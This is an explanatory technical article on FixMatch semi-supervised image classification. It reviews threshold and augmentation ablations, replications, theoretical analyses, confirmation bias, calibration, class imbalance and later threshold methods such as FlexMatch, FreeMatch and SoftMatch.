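| Threshold τ | Test error | Unlabelled images retained | Wrong labels among those retained |
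|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.40 | 100.00 | 6.39 |
| 0.50 | 5.87 | 100.00 | 5.40 |
| 0.75 | 5.09 | 99.82 | 5.35 |
| 0.85 | 5.12 | 99.31 | 4.32 |
| 0.90 | 4.90 | 99.21 | 3.85 |
| 0.95 | 4.84 | 98.13 | 3.47 |
| 0.97 | 5.00 | 96.35 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 5.05 | 92.14 | 2.06 |

The formula for the "mask rate" in the original paper counts the unlabelled images that pass the threshold, although the text describes it as the number of examples masked out. At a threshold of 0.95, FixMatch therefore rejected only 1.87% of the unlabelled images.

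A higher threshold gives fewer but more accurate pseudo-labels. Sohn and colleagues concluded that quality matters more than quantity, because wrong labels lead to confirmation bias. The results at lower thresholds fit this explanation. Above 0.95, however, the test error did not improve even though the share of wrong labels kept falling.

Between confidence thresholds of 0.90 and 0.99, the test error varies by 0.21 percentage points, or 21 of the 10,000 test images. That is less than the typical difference between folds, so 0.95 is not clearly better than nearby thresholds. The table gives stronger evidence against very low thresholds, since the error at 0.25 is 1.56 points higher than at 0.95.

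Li and colleagues also found that the error changed little with the threshold. They tried thresholds from 0.7 to 0.98 with 250 labels, and the error stayed between 6.19% and 6.54%, with the best result at 0.98.

Results from one set of labels can't show whether the same threshold would suit other datasets, or even CIFAR-10 with 40 labels. The ImageNet experiments used thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9. The table also leaves out early training, when the threshold rejects far more images. Runs with thresholds of 0.50 and 0.75 ended with nearly the same share of wrong pseudo-labels but had test errors of 5.87% and 5.09%. Differences earlier in training might explain that gap, though some of it could be chance.

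The ablation also compared hard labels with sharpened soft ones. With a confidence threshold, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. Hard labels are simpler because they don't require choosing how much to sharpen.

### Augmentation

FixMatch depends more heavily on the difference between its two kinds of augmentation. Sohn and colleagues changed each side in turn:

| Copy that supplies the label | Copy the model trains on | Result |
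|---|---|---|
| Weak | Strong | 4.84% error |
| Strong | Strong | Training diverged early |
| Unaltered | Strong | The model overfitted its pseudo-labels |
| Weak | Weak | Accuracy peaked at 45%, then fell to 12% |

The last row is close to plain pseudo-labelling with a threshold. A model that is confident about one lightly altered copy of an image will usually be confident about another, so training on the second copy mostly reinforces its existing answer. In that run, FixMatch lost nearly everything it had learned. These failures are far too large to be explained by the particular set of labels used, but a single set can't show whether weak augmentation would fail as badly with more labels or a different network.

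The exact mix of distortions matters less. Removing Cutout, which blanks out a square of the image, raised the error from 4.84% to 6.15%, and so did removing only CTAugment's other distortions. Both parts help, but FixMatch trains properly with either one alone.

Most of these distortions only make sense for images. Sohn and colleagues also tried two replacements that work on any kind of data, this time on five folds with 250 labels. Ordinary strong augmentation gave an error of 5.07%. Blending pairs of inputs, as in MixUp, gave 10.99%, about the same as MixMatch's 11.05%. Virtual adversarial training, which makes small changes calculated to disturb the model's prediction, gave 32.26%. Much of FixMatch's accuracy on photographs therefore comes from knowing which changes leave the subject recognisable.

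Using more unlabelled images in each batch also reduced the error significantly, and Li and colleagues confirmed this in their own implementation.

### Optimiser and weight decay

Papers on semi-supervised learning had seldom examined ordinary training settings, but some of these affected FixMatch more than the threshold did. One of them is momentum, which makes the updates larger when successive gradients agree. If the gradient stays the same, the size of the updates approaches η/(1 − β) times the gradient, where η is the learning rate and β the momentum. The table adds this effective learning rate to some of the error rates that Sohn and colleagues measured:

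| Momentum β | Learning rate η | Effective learning rate η/(1 − β) | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 6.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 5.79 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.27 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 4.84 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.74 |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 3 | 21.97 |
| 0.999 | 0.03 | 30 | 84.33 |

The error is lowest at an effective learning rate of about 0.3 and rises on either side. Momentum may not be essential, since a higher learning rate mostly makes up for removing it. Updates ten times too large raise the error far more than updates ten times too small.

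Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the size of the update for each weight, had an error of 5.37% at its best learning rate, slightly worse than the standard optimiser's 4.84%. Adam was also much more sensitive to the learning rate, and at 0.002 its error was at least 13.93%. With the standard optimiser, a constant learning rate gave an error of 5.70%, compared with 4.84% for the cosine schedule and 4.95% for one of the linear schedules.

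Weight decay can have an even larger effect when labels are few. Setting it ten times too high or too low could lower accuracy by ten percentage points or more, and a user without a large labelled validation set might not notice the mistake.

Sohn and colleagues concluded that the same technique can't always be compared directly across different implementations, even when they use the same network. A method that appears better may simply have better training settings.

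### Replications

Several groups have reproduced the CIFAR-10 results. The table compares test errors, in per cent, for FixMatch with RandAugment.

| Experiment | 40 labels | 250 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sohn and colleagues, five folds | 13.81 | 5.07 | 4.26 |
| Li and colleagues, one fold | 10.04 | 5.29 | 4.36 |
| Zhang and colleagues, median of last 20 checkpoints | 7.99 | 5.12 | 4.46 |
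| Zhang and colleagues, best checkpoint | 7.47 | 4.86 | 4.21 |

Li and colleagues reimplemented FixMatch from scratch, and each run took about 68 hours on one graphics processor. They had to consult Google's code for details missing from the original paper, and they could not confirm that CTAugment works better than RandAugment on CIFAR-10. *A Realistic Evaluation of Semi-Supervised Learning for Fine-Grained Classification* (2021) reports 95.68% accuracy with 4,000 labels, almost the same as the original 95.74%, and describes the learning rate, batch size and length of training as crucial.

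Zhang and colleagues built the shared code library TorchSSL and ran each setting with three seeds. Their two rows differ because test error varies between checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model. Picking the checkpoint with the lowest test error makes a method look better than it would in practice, because a user has no test labels. Sohn and colleagues used the median of the last checkpoints. Zhang and colleagues consider the median unfair to methods that learn quickly and then overfit later in a long run, so they report both figures. Wallin and colleagues also report both for their own method, and note that other papers don't make clear which one they use.

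FixMatch's lead over UDA nearly disappears in TorchSSL. In the original experiments with 250 CIFAR-10 labels, UDA's error was 8.82% and FixMatch's was 5.07%. In TorchSSL, the medians were 5.46% and 5.12%. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, the best TorchSSL checkpoints had errors of 46.39% for UDA and 46.42% for FixMatch. Much of FixMatch's lead over UDA in 2020 may therefore have come from implementation details. This fits the ablation in which hard and sharpened labels performed about equally well. ReMixMatch kept its advantage on CIFAR-100 in TorchSSL, with an error of 42.75% for 400 labels.

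The ImageNet result has been checked less thoroughly. Zhang and colleagues measured a top-1 error of 43.66% for FixMatch, far above the original 28.54%, but they used just under 8% of the labels and stopped training before the model had fully converged.

### Pre-trained networks and other kinds of data

All the experiments described so far, apart from a few in the fine-grained study, started from random weights. *USB* compares 14 methods that start from pre-trained networks, on 15 datasets of images, text and audio. On the image datasets, FixMatch ranked sixth and ReMixMatch first.

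FixMatch still beat supervised training in all nine image settings, but by very different amounts. On EuroSAT (satellite images), it reduced the error from 27.12% to 12.48% with 20 labels. On TissueMNIST (images of kidney cells), it reduced the error only from 59.91% to 55.95% with 80 labels, while training on all the labels gave 29.15%. *USB* suggests that biased pseudo-labels may be the cause.

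Unlabelled images also help less when the network is pre-trained. With 400 labels on CIFAR-100, a pre-trained network had an error of 26.08% without the unlabelled images and 19.48% with FixMatch. In the original experiments, which started from random weights, FixMatch with RandAugment reduced the error from 79.47% to 48.85%.

On the text and audio tasks in *USB*, FixMatch had a higher average error than supervised training in two of 19 settings. In a news-classification task with 40 labels, FixMatch raised the error from 15.01% to 22.80%. On restaurant reviews with 250 labels, the difference was negligible (50.34% with FixMatch and 50.27% without it).

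## Why can a model learn from its own guesses, and when do they mislead it?

If a model labels an image and then trains on that same copy, the pseudo-label adds almost no new information. The model computed the label from its own weights, so training it to repeat a confident answer barely changes them.

FixMatch gets its new information from two other sources, the choice of augmentations and the unlabelled images. The people who chose the augmentations know that a darkened or partly covered cat is still a cat, so the model can use its guess on an easy view as the label for a hard one. The unlabelled images show which pictures resemble each other. When the model learns to classify one image, its predictions on similar images change too. Some of those predictions then pass the threshold, and the label spreads to more images.

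### Labels spreading along a line

To illustrate this spreading, suppose ten points lie on a line, at positions 1 to 7 and 10 to 12. Only two start with labels, "cat" at 1 and "dog" at 10. In each round, every labelled point passes its label to all unlabelled points within a distance of 1.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round in which the label arrives | Given | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Given | 1 | 2 |
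| Label from spreading | Cat | Cat | Cat | Cat | Cat | Cat | Cat | Dog | Dog | Dog |
| Label of the nearest given point | Cat | Cat | Cat | Cat | Cat | Dog | Dog | Dog | Dog | Dog |
| True class, case A | Cat | Cat | Cat | Cat | Cat | Cat | Cat | Dog | Dog | Dog |
| True class, case B | Cat | Cat | Cat | Cat | Dog | Dog | Dog | Dog | Dog | Dog |

The cat label stops spreading at 7 because the next point is 3 away. In case A, this gap separates the true classes, so spreading labels every point correctly. A simpler rule that gives each point the label of the nearest originally labelled point gets 6 and 7 wrong.

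In case B, the true boundary runs through the middle of the first cluster. Spreading makes three mistakes (5, 6 and 7), while the simpler rule makes one. The positions and given labels are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the data which case applies.

The result also depends on the gap staying empty. With two extra points at 8 and 9, the dog label would cross the gap and reach 7 and 6 before the cat label did. One kind of targeted poisoning is based on an attacker adding such points.

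Loosely speaking, two images are neighbours in FixMatch if training on one changes the prediction on the other. The method doesn't use a fixed distance or keep a list of neighbours.

### When spreading corrects mistakes

The line example starts from correct labels, but many of a model's first guesses are wrong. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, proved that under certain conditions a classifier trained on such guesses is more accurate than the guesses. They analysed a simpler procedure than FixMatch, in which a first model labels all the unlabelled data once, with no confidence threshold. A second model then learns to match those pseudo-labels while giving the same answer for altered versions of each example.

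Their main assumption is called expansion. Two examples count as neighbours if some augmented version of one nearly coincides with some augmented version of the other. Take any group V that makes up at most a share a of class i, and let N(V) be the group together with all its neighbours. The class satisfies (a, c)-expansion if

Pᵢ(N(V)) ≥ min{c · Pᵢ(V), 1}

where Pᵢ is the share of class i that a group makes up. With c = 6, a group that contains 5% of all cats must have a neighbourhood that contains at least 30% of them. If the model has mislabelled exactly that 5%, the mistakes have correctly labelled neighbours that make up at least another 25% of the class.

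The second assumption, separation, is that neighbours rarely belong to different classes. Let ε be the largest share of examples that augmentation can turn into a different class. Case B violates separation because the points at 4 and 5 are neighbours with different true classes.

Under both assumptions, the error of the second model has an upper limit:

final error ≤ 2/(c − 1) · (pseudo-label error) + 2c/(c − 1) · ε

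The theorem requires that c be above 3 and that fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels in every class be wrong. If ā is the share of wrong pseudo-labels in the worst class, c cannot exceed 1/ā, however well the data expand.

Suppose 10% of the pseudo-labels are wrong in every class, c is 6 and ε is 0.1%. The limit is then 0.4 × 10% + 2.4 × 0.1%, or 4.24%, less than half the original error. If the overall error is still 10% but one class has 30% of its pseudo-labels wrong, c falls to about 3.3 and the limit rises to about 8.9%, so mistakes concentrated in one class are harder to correct.

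The proof is easiest to follow when the second model is perfectly consistent, so that neighbours always get the same label. If the model copies a wrong pseudo-label, it also gives that wrong label to the example's neighbours in the same class. Many of those neighbours have correct pseudo-labels, which the model then contradicts. By expansion, a model that copies a large group of mistakes contradicts more correct pseudo-labels than it matches wrong ones. The model that best fits the pseudo-labels therefore corrects most of the mistakes.

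Wei and colleagues suggest that this may explain why strong augmentation helps, since heavier distortion gives each image more neighbours and so increases c. But distortion heavy enough to change what an image shows also increases ε.

Expansion is hard to check on real photographs because it concerns every image a class could contain, and the images in a training set are usually too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues used an image generator, BigGAN, to stand in for the full range of images. When they searched everything it could produce, they found correctly classified neighbours for typical misclassified images. The closest matches among 100,000 generated training images were much further away. This supports the expansion assumption, but generated images may vary more smoothly than real photographs do.

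### Learning the features that the labels missed

The expansion theorem treats the classifier as a black box. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning*, instead analysed what a small convolutional network learns during FixMatch training.

They assume that each class has two features, either of which is enough to identify it. A car, for example, might have wheels and headlights. Most images show both features clearly ("multi-view" images), and a few show only one ("single-view" images). Strong augmentation sometimes removes a feature, as Cutout does when its blank square covers the wheels, but never both features of a multi-view image.

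In this model, FixMatch training has two phases:

- **Before the pseudo-labels pass the threshold.** The network learns mainly from the labelled images and picks up one feature per class, say the wheels. That is enough to classify nearly all the labelled images, so little pressure remains to learn the headlights.
- **After they pass it.** The network sees wheels in the weakly augmented copy and confidently predicts "car". If strong augmentation hides the wheels, only the headlights remain, and the network has to learn them in order to predict "car" again.

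According to the main theorem, with enough classes, unlabelled images and training steps, FixMatch almost certainly learns both features of each class and classifies both multi-view and single-view test images correctly. Supervised training on the same labelled images learns only one feature per class. It still classifies multi-view images correctly, but gets about half of the single-view images wrong.

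This accounts for only part of FixMatch's advantage. Single-view images are rare in the theoretical model and become rarer as the number of classes grows, so supervised training would still have a low overall error. But in the CIFAR-10 experiments with 40 labels, supervised training misclassified nearly two thirds of the test images. The theorem assumes enough labelled data to classify ordinary images correctly, and four images per class are too few.

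The analysis also treats weak augmentation as no change. Li, Pan and colleagues report experiments in which it made little difference, but Sohn and colleagues found that the model overfitted its pseudo-labels without it.

If the theory is right that the benefit comes from hiding learned features, then aiming the blank square at those features should work better than placing it at random. Li, Pan and colleagues built a variant, SA-FixMatch, that aims the square using Grad-CAM, a technique for finding the image regions that contributed most to a prediction. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

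| Dataset and labels | Supervised | FixMatch | SA-FixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 400 | 11.45 | 55.16 | 55.57 |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 | 63.77 | 77.25 | 77.46 |
| STL-10, 40 | 23.61 | 70.00 | 71.81 |
| Imagewoof, 250 | 25.94 | 43.00 | 46.73 |
| Imagewoof, 2,000 | 60.77 | 74.05 | 75.62 |
| ImageNet, 100,000 | 44.62 | 50.80 | 52.18 |

The gains are clearest on Imagewoof (a set of dog breeds) and ImageNet, where the subject often fills less than a quarter of the picture and a random square is likely to miss it. In CIFAR-100 images, the subject fills most of the frame and aiming the square makes little difference, although it raised accuracy from 48.65% to 52.71% when the square was only 4 pixels wide. This pattern fits the theory well, but it doesn't show that real classes have the kind of separate features the proof assumes.

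Both theories assume that every image belongs to a known class. The feature-learning analysis also assumes that the labelled and unlabelled images come from the same distribution, that the classes are balanced, and that the threshold is high enough to make the pseudo-labels correct. Even unpoisoned data can violate all of these assumptions.

### Confirmation bias

When FixMatch accepts the pseudo-label "dog" for a picture of a cat, training on that label also makes the model more likely to predict "dog" for similar cats. Once its confidence in those predictions passes the threshold, FixMatch trains on those cats as dogs too. This is called confirmation bias, and only correctly labelled images that resemble the mislabelled cats can counteract it.

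Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning*, tracked how a network's prediction for an image of a handwritten 4 changed during training. Training with correct pseudo-labels raised the probability of 4, while training with wrong ones lowered it and raised the probability of 7. Each step had a small effect, but the effects accumulated.

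Accepting less certain guesses can make a model more confident in its mistakes. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning*, lowered FlexMatch's threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 on CIFAR-100 and examined images near the boundaries between classes. Accuracy on these images hardly changed, from 33.28% to 34.15%, but the average cross-entropy against their true labels rose from 5.01 to 6.58. The geometric mean of the probability the model gave to the true class therefore fell from about 0.7% to 0.14%.

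They also tried adding some of the rejected images back into training with their original pseudo-labels. The error of RegMixMatch, a 2025 method, rose from 39.55% to 44.51%, but its standard deviation between runs was about 5 points. The error of another method, FreeMatch, changed by only 0.19 points. These results are weaker evidence of harm than the change in cross-entropy.

A high threshold also makes FixMatch reject many of the images that could help the model learn where one class ends and another begins. Halfway through a FixMatch run, Jiang and colleagues divided each image's distance from the centre of its own class by its distance from the nearest other class. The median ratio was 0.425 for accepted images and 0.985 for rejected ones, where 1 means equally far from both.

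*DualFete* (2025) mentions two other ways researchers have tried to limit confirmation bias: soft labels, which express less certainty, and a minimum share of labelled examples in each batch. FixMatch already sets such a minimum by reserving 64 places in each batch for labelled images.

### Overconfidence

The threshold works best when confidence is a good guide to accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, about 95% of its predictions with a confidence of 0.95 are correct. Researchers often measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

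ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total.

Rahman, Mohan and colleagues (2025) found in *CalibrateMix* that FixMatch was badly overconfident on CIFAR-100. Fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with more than 90% confidence were correct. Late in training, FixMatch was still using wrong pseudo-labels for more than 13% of the unlabelled images, compared with about 3.5% of retained images in the CIFAR-10 threshold experiment.

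The table shows their results for FixMatch, in per cent.

| Dataset | Labels per class | Test error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 7.29 | 5.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | 400 | 4.30 | 2.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 44.45 | 35.88 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25 | 29.88 | 21.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 22.88 | 15.73 |
| SVHN | 4 | 3.65 | 1.02 |
| STL-10 | 4 | 36.34 | 32.66 |
| STL-10 | 100 | 6.20 | 4.22 |

On CIFAR-100 with four labels per class, the model's accuracy was about 56%. If its confidence exceeded its accuracy in every bin, its average confidence must have been about 91%. A threshold of 0.95 can't reliably separate right guesses from wrong ones in a model like that.

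*Do not trust what you trust* (2024) suggests that pseudo-labels may be a source of the miscalibration because they push predictions towards low entropy. But overconfidence isn't unique to FixMatch. Supervised training with all the CIFAR-100 labels still had an ECE of 6.77%.

Better calibration doesn't always improve accuracy much. Rahman and colleagues added a form of MixUp that blends images that are easy for the model with hard ones. On CIFAR-100 with 25 labels per class, this cut the ECE from 21.19% to 12.68%, but the test error fell only from 29.88% to 28.34%.

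### Class imbalance

Outside benchmark datasets, some classes are usually much more common than others. A model trained on such data tends to be biased towards the common classes, and its pseudo-labels have the same bias. FixMatch then trains the model on those pseudo-labels, which strengthens the bias.

Researchers study this by removing different numbers of images from each class of CIFAR-10. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest. Cheng and colleagues report that FixMatch's balanced accuracy, its average accuracy across classes, was 79.2% at a ratio of 50, 71.5% at 100 and 68.4% at 150. At a ratio of 100, their method for reducing the bias reached 84.8%, so a shortage of images in the rare classes can't explain all of FixMatch's drop in accuracy.

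FixMatch can do much worse on the rarest classes than its average accuracy suggests. In an experiment with a ratio of 100 in *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025), it recognised 78% of the images in an average class but only 48% in the worst one. The expansion theorem requires a pseudo-labeller to get less than a third of each class wrong, so it would not cover one that got 52% of a class wrong.

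Cheng and colleagues exposed the bias by giving the network a single-colour image. The image contains no evidence for any class, so the network's prediction shows its default bias. During FixMatch training, this prediction drifted towards the common classes until it closely matched their shares of the training data.

Starting from a large pre-trained model doesn't remove the problem. *ULFine* (2025) found that when such models were fine-tuned on imbalanced data, they still did worse on rare classes and became overconfident about common ones.

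### Images from no known class

FixMatch has no "none of these" class. The class probabilities must add up to 1, so a model trained to recognise five kinds of object has to divide its probability among those five even when the picture shows something else. If one of those probabilities reaches the threshold, FixMatch trains on a wrong label.

Earlier studies often measured the damage by replacing images of known classes with images of unknown ones. This mixes two effects, because the model also loses useful images. He, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model*, kept the known-class images fixed and added unknown-class ones. They used five CIFAR-10 classes as known, with 100 labels, and drew the extra images from the remaining five. The table shows accuracy on the known classes, in per cent.

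| Method | No unknown-class images | All unknown-class images added |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 61.7 | 61.7 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 67.7 | 65.4 |
| UDA | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| FixMatch | 61.2 | 36.5 |
| FlexMatch | 77.0 | 63.8 |
| FreeMatch | 76.0 | 44.0 |
| ICT | 61.8 | 62.1 |

FixMatch lost almost 25 percentage points, but its starting point was suspiciously low. Even without unknown classes, it did slightly worse than supervised training, which it had far outperformed on CIFAR-10 in other studies. The size of the drop may therefore be due as much to this implementation as to the method. FixMatch also did well on STL-10, even though that dataset includes images from unknown classes.

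Some extra images improved FixMatch's accuracy. When the extra images all came from one unknown class, accuracy ranged from 50.4% to 71.0%, depending on the class. Adding handwritten digits, which look nothing like the known classes, raised accuracy to about 70%. Irrelevant images are unlikely to teach a model much about animals and vehicles, so these gains are another sign that the original FixMatch run was poor.

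FlexMatch and FreeMatch adapt their thresholds during training, but both still lost accuracy. The accuracy of ICT, which trains on blends of unlabelled images, stayed almost constant. However, ICT was no better than supervised training to begin with, so its accuracy may have been stable only because it learned little from the unlabelled images.

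## How have later methods changed the threshold, and what is used now?

A fixed threshold of 0.95 limits FixMatch's accuracy most on the classes that are hardest to learn. On CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, Zhang and colleagues found that FixMatch was only 56.35% accurate after 200,000 steps because it still did poorly on half of the classes. Their method, FlexMatch, sets a threshold for each class and was 94.29% accurate after the same number of steps.

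Dash, FlexMatch, FreeMatch and SoftMatch are four well-known successors to FixMatch, published from 2021 to 2023. They change how FixMatch selects pseudo-labels and keep most of the rest. They helped a lot when labels were scarce and very little otherwise. Large pre-trained models have since made it less certain that unlabelled images help at all.

### What a fixed threshold costs

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *FreeMatch*, analysed a simple case with two equally common classes, each spread along a line in a bell curve. The model's probability for the right-hand class at position x is

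s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(x − m)))

where m is the midpoint between the two classes. β stands for progress in training, because a model with a larger β becomes confident closer to the midpoint. With a threshold τ, a point gets a pseudo-label only if it is at least ln(τ/(1 − τ))/β from the midpoint.

Suppose the centres of the classes are 2 apart and each class has a standard deviation of 1. The formula then gives these results:

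| Stage of training | Threshold | Points accepted | Wrong labels among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (β = 1) | 0.95 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| Early (β = 1) | 0.70 | 59.3% | 5.5% |
| Late (β = 4) | 0.95 | 64.5% | 6.4% |
| Late (β = 4) | 0.70 | 89.8% | 12.6% |

Early in training, the high threshold leaves nearly all the data unused, while the low one would admit far more with a modest increase in errors. Later, the low threshold nearly doubles the share of wrong labels among the accepted points, from 6.4% to 12.6%. Wang and colleagues concluded that the threshold should start low and rise as the model becomes more confident.

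A high threshold can also favour one class. If the two classes are equally common but the right-hand class has twice the spread, 8.3% of all points get the right-hand class's label early in training and only 2.5% get the other label.

### Thresholds that change during training

Dash, by Xu, Shang and colleagues (2021), selects images by their loss instead of their confidence. It computes the cross-entropy between the pseudo-label and the prediction on the strong copy, as FixMatch does, and keeps the image if

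H(q̂ᵢ, f(strong(uᵢ))) ≤ ρₜ, where ρₜ = Cγ^(−(t−1)) ρ̂

Here ρ̂ is the average loss on the labelled images after a short warm-up, C is 1.0001 and γ is 1.27. The limit ρₜ falls every nine epochs until it reaches 0.05.

If ρ̂ is 1, Dash begins by accepting any image whose pseudo-label has a probability of at least 0.37 on the strong copy. After 13 reductions, around epoch 127 of 1,024, the loss limit reaches its minimum and the required probability is about 0.95. FixMatch uses a similar threshold but applies it to the weak copy. Because Dash applies its threshold to the strong copy, once the limit is low it stops using images whose two copies get different predictions. Those images have the most influence in FixMatch.

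FreeMatch sets its threshold from the model's average confidence, with no schedule to choose:

τₜ = λτₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) × (average confidence on the unlabelled batch)

The threshold starts at 1 divided by the number of classes and rises as the model grows more confident. λ controls how slowly the threshold changes.

### Thresholds for each class

FlexMatch estimates how well the model has learned each class by counting confident predictions. Let n(c) be the number of unlabelled images whose latest prediction above 0.95 was class c, and N the total number of unlabelled images. The threshold for class c is

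τ(c) = 0.95 × r(c) / (2 − r(c)), where r(c) = n(c) / max{largest n, N − Σn}

The term N − Σn is the number of images that have never passed 0.95. At the start that is all of them, so every r(c) is near zero and FlexMatch trains on almost every pseudo-label, right or wrong. Later the largest class count becomes the denominator. The class with the most confident predictions then has a threshold of 0.95, and the other classes have lower thresholds.

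Zhang and colleagues found that including the unused images in the denominator reduced the error by about 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1 point on CIFAR-100. When these images are left out, the thresholds can swing widely early in training because the counts are small.

The counts measure progress fairly only if the classes are about equally common. In SVHN some digits are rarer than others, so their thresholds stay low even after the model has learned them, and the model keeps training on wrong pseudo-labels. Zhang and colleagues give this as the probable reason FlexMatch did worse than FixMatch on SVHN.

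FreeMatch also adjusts its threshold for each class, using the running average p̃(c) of the probability the model gives to that class:

τₜ(c) = τₜ × p̃(c) / (largest p̃)

With an overall threshold of 0.8 and average predictions of 0.5 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.2 for horse, the class thresholds would be 0.80, 0.48 and 0.32. FreeMatch also adds a loss that encourages the model to predict a variety of classes.

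FreeMatch's class scaling seems to matter more than its overall threshold. On CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, the error was 7.47% with the fixed threshold, 6.06% with the overall threshold alone, 5.13% with class scaling alone, and 4.92% with both.

FreeMatch still needed some manual settings. On SVHN, Wang and colleagues found that low thresholds early in training hurt the model, so they kept the threshold between 0.90 and 0.95 and trained on labelled images alone for the first two epochs. They also used one of two weights for the extra loss, depending on the dataset and number of labels.

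### Weights in place of a cut-off

Any cut-off gives full weight to a prediction just above it and none to one just below. *SoftMatch* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) illustrated the problem with a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents and four labelled points. On this dataset, FixMatch excluded about 71% of the correct pseudo-labels. FlexMatch used more of them, but about 16% of the pseudo-labels it used were wrong.

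SoftMatch gives every pseudo-label a weight that depends on its confidence c:

w = exp(−(c − m)² / 2v) if c is below m, and w = 1 otherwise

Here m is a running average of the model's confidence on unlabelled images, and v is a quarter of the running variance. A prediction of average confidence or higher gets full weight, and the weight drops smoothly below that. SoftMatch computes the weight from a prediction corrected for class balance, much as in distribution alignment, but takes the pseudo-label from the uncorrected prediction. Chen, Tao and colleagues argue that correcting the label as well would probably create more mistakes.

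DoubleMatch, by Wallin and colleagues, keeps FixMatch's threshold but also learns from the rejected images. It adds a loss that needs no pseudo-label and applies to every unlabelled image, making the network's internal features for the weak and strong copies more similar. With 10,000 labels on CIFAR-100, this reduced the error from 23.18% to 21.69% in about a third of the training steps. But with 40 labels on CIFAR-10, the error was higher than FixMatch's (14.02% against 11.39%).

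### The same three predictions under three methods

Suppose there are 9,000 unlabelled images of cats, dogs and horses. Counting each image by its most recent prediction above 0.95 gives 3,000 cats, 2,850 dogs and 1,500 horses. The other 1,650 images have never passed 0.95. FlexMatch's r(c) is then 1 for cat, 0.95 for dog and 0.5 for horse. For SoftMatch, suppose the average confidence is 0.85 and the variance is 0.04, so v is 0.01. This example leaves out SoftMatch's correction for class balance.

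| Prediction on the weak copy | FixMatch weight | FlexMatch threshold | FlexMatch weight | SoftMatch weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, confidence 0.97 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog, confidence 0.80 | 0 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Horse, confidence 0.60 | 0 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.04 |

FixMatch uses only the cat image. FlexMatch also uses the horse image at full weight because horses have the fewest confident predictions of any class, even though the model is less sure of the horse than of the dog. SoftMatch gives the dog most of its weight and almost ignores the horse. If the model predicts horses too rarely, its correction for class balance would raise the horse's weight.

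FlexMatch therefore carries the largest risk for this horse. A correct label gives the model a much-needed example, but a wrong one counts as much in training as the confidently labelled cat.

### Results from 2021 to 2023

The table shows error rates in per cent from the shared TorchSSL code. All the networks started from random weights, and the figures come from the best checkpoint of each run.

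| Dataset and labels | FixMatch | Dash | FlexMatch | FreeMatch | SoftMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40 | 7.47 | 8.93 | 4.97 | 4.90 | 4.91 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 4.21 | 4.36 | 4.19 | 4.10 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, 400 | 46.42 | 44.82 | 39.94 | 37.98 | 37.10 |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 | 22.20 | 21.88 | 21.90 | 21.68 | 22.03 |
| SVHN, 40 | 3.81 | 2.19 | 8.19 | 1.97 | 2.33 |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 1.96 | 1.97 | 6.72 | 1.96 | 2.01 |
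| STL-10, 40 | 35.97 | 34.52 | 29.15 | 15.56 | 21.42 |
| STL-10, 1,000 | 6.25 | 6.39 | 5.77 | 5.63 | 5.73 |
| ImageNet, 100,000 | 43.66 | – | 41.85 | 40.57 | 40.52 |

The largest gain over FixMatch is on STL-10 with 40 labels, where FreeMatch cut the error by 20 percentage points and SoftMatch by almost 15. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, all five methods are within about a third of a point of each other.

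Dash is the least convincing of the four. In Xu and colleagues' own experiments, it beat the published FixMatch results in every setting. But they also doubled the initial learning rate, used soft labels early in training and averaged the unlabelled loss over the accepted images only, so the changing threshold may not explain the whole gain. In the shared code, Dash did slightly worse than FixMatch in several settings.

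FlexMatch and its successors also learn faster than FixMatch. With 400 labels on CIFAR-100, FlexMatch passed FixMatch's final accuracy after 50,000 steps, about a twentieth of a full run. Zhang and colleagues say its thresholds add almost no computation, but on ImageNet, Wang and colleagues measured 0.6 seconds per step for FlexMatch and 0.4 for both FixMatch and FreeMatch. FlexMatch is slower because it keeps a record for every unlabelled image.

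### Do unlabelled images still help a pre-trained model?

These benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest, because few people would train an image classifier from random weights. They would usually adapt a vision foundation model, a large network already trained on millions of images or more. Examples are CLIP, which was trained on images with captions, and DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. The labelled images are then needed only to adapt the model to the new task.

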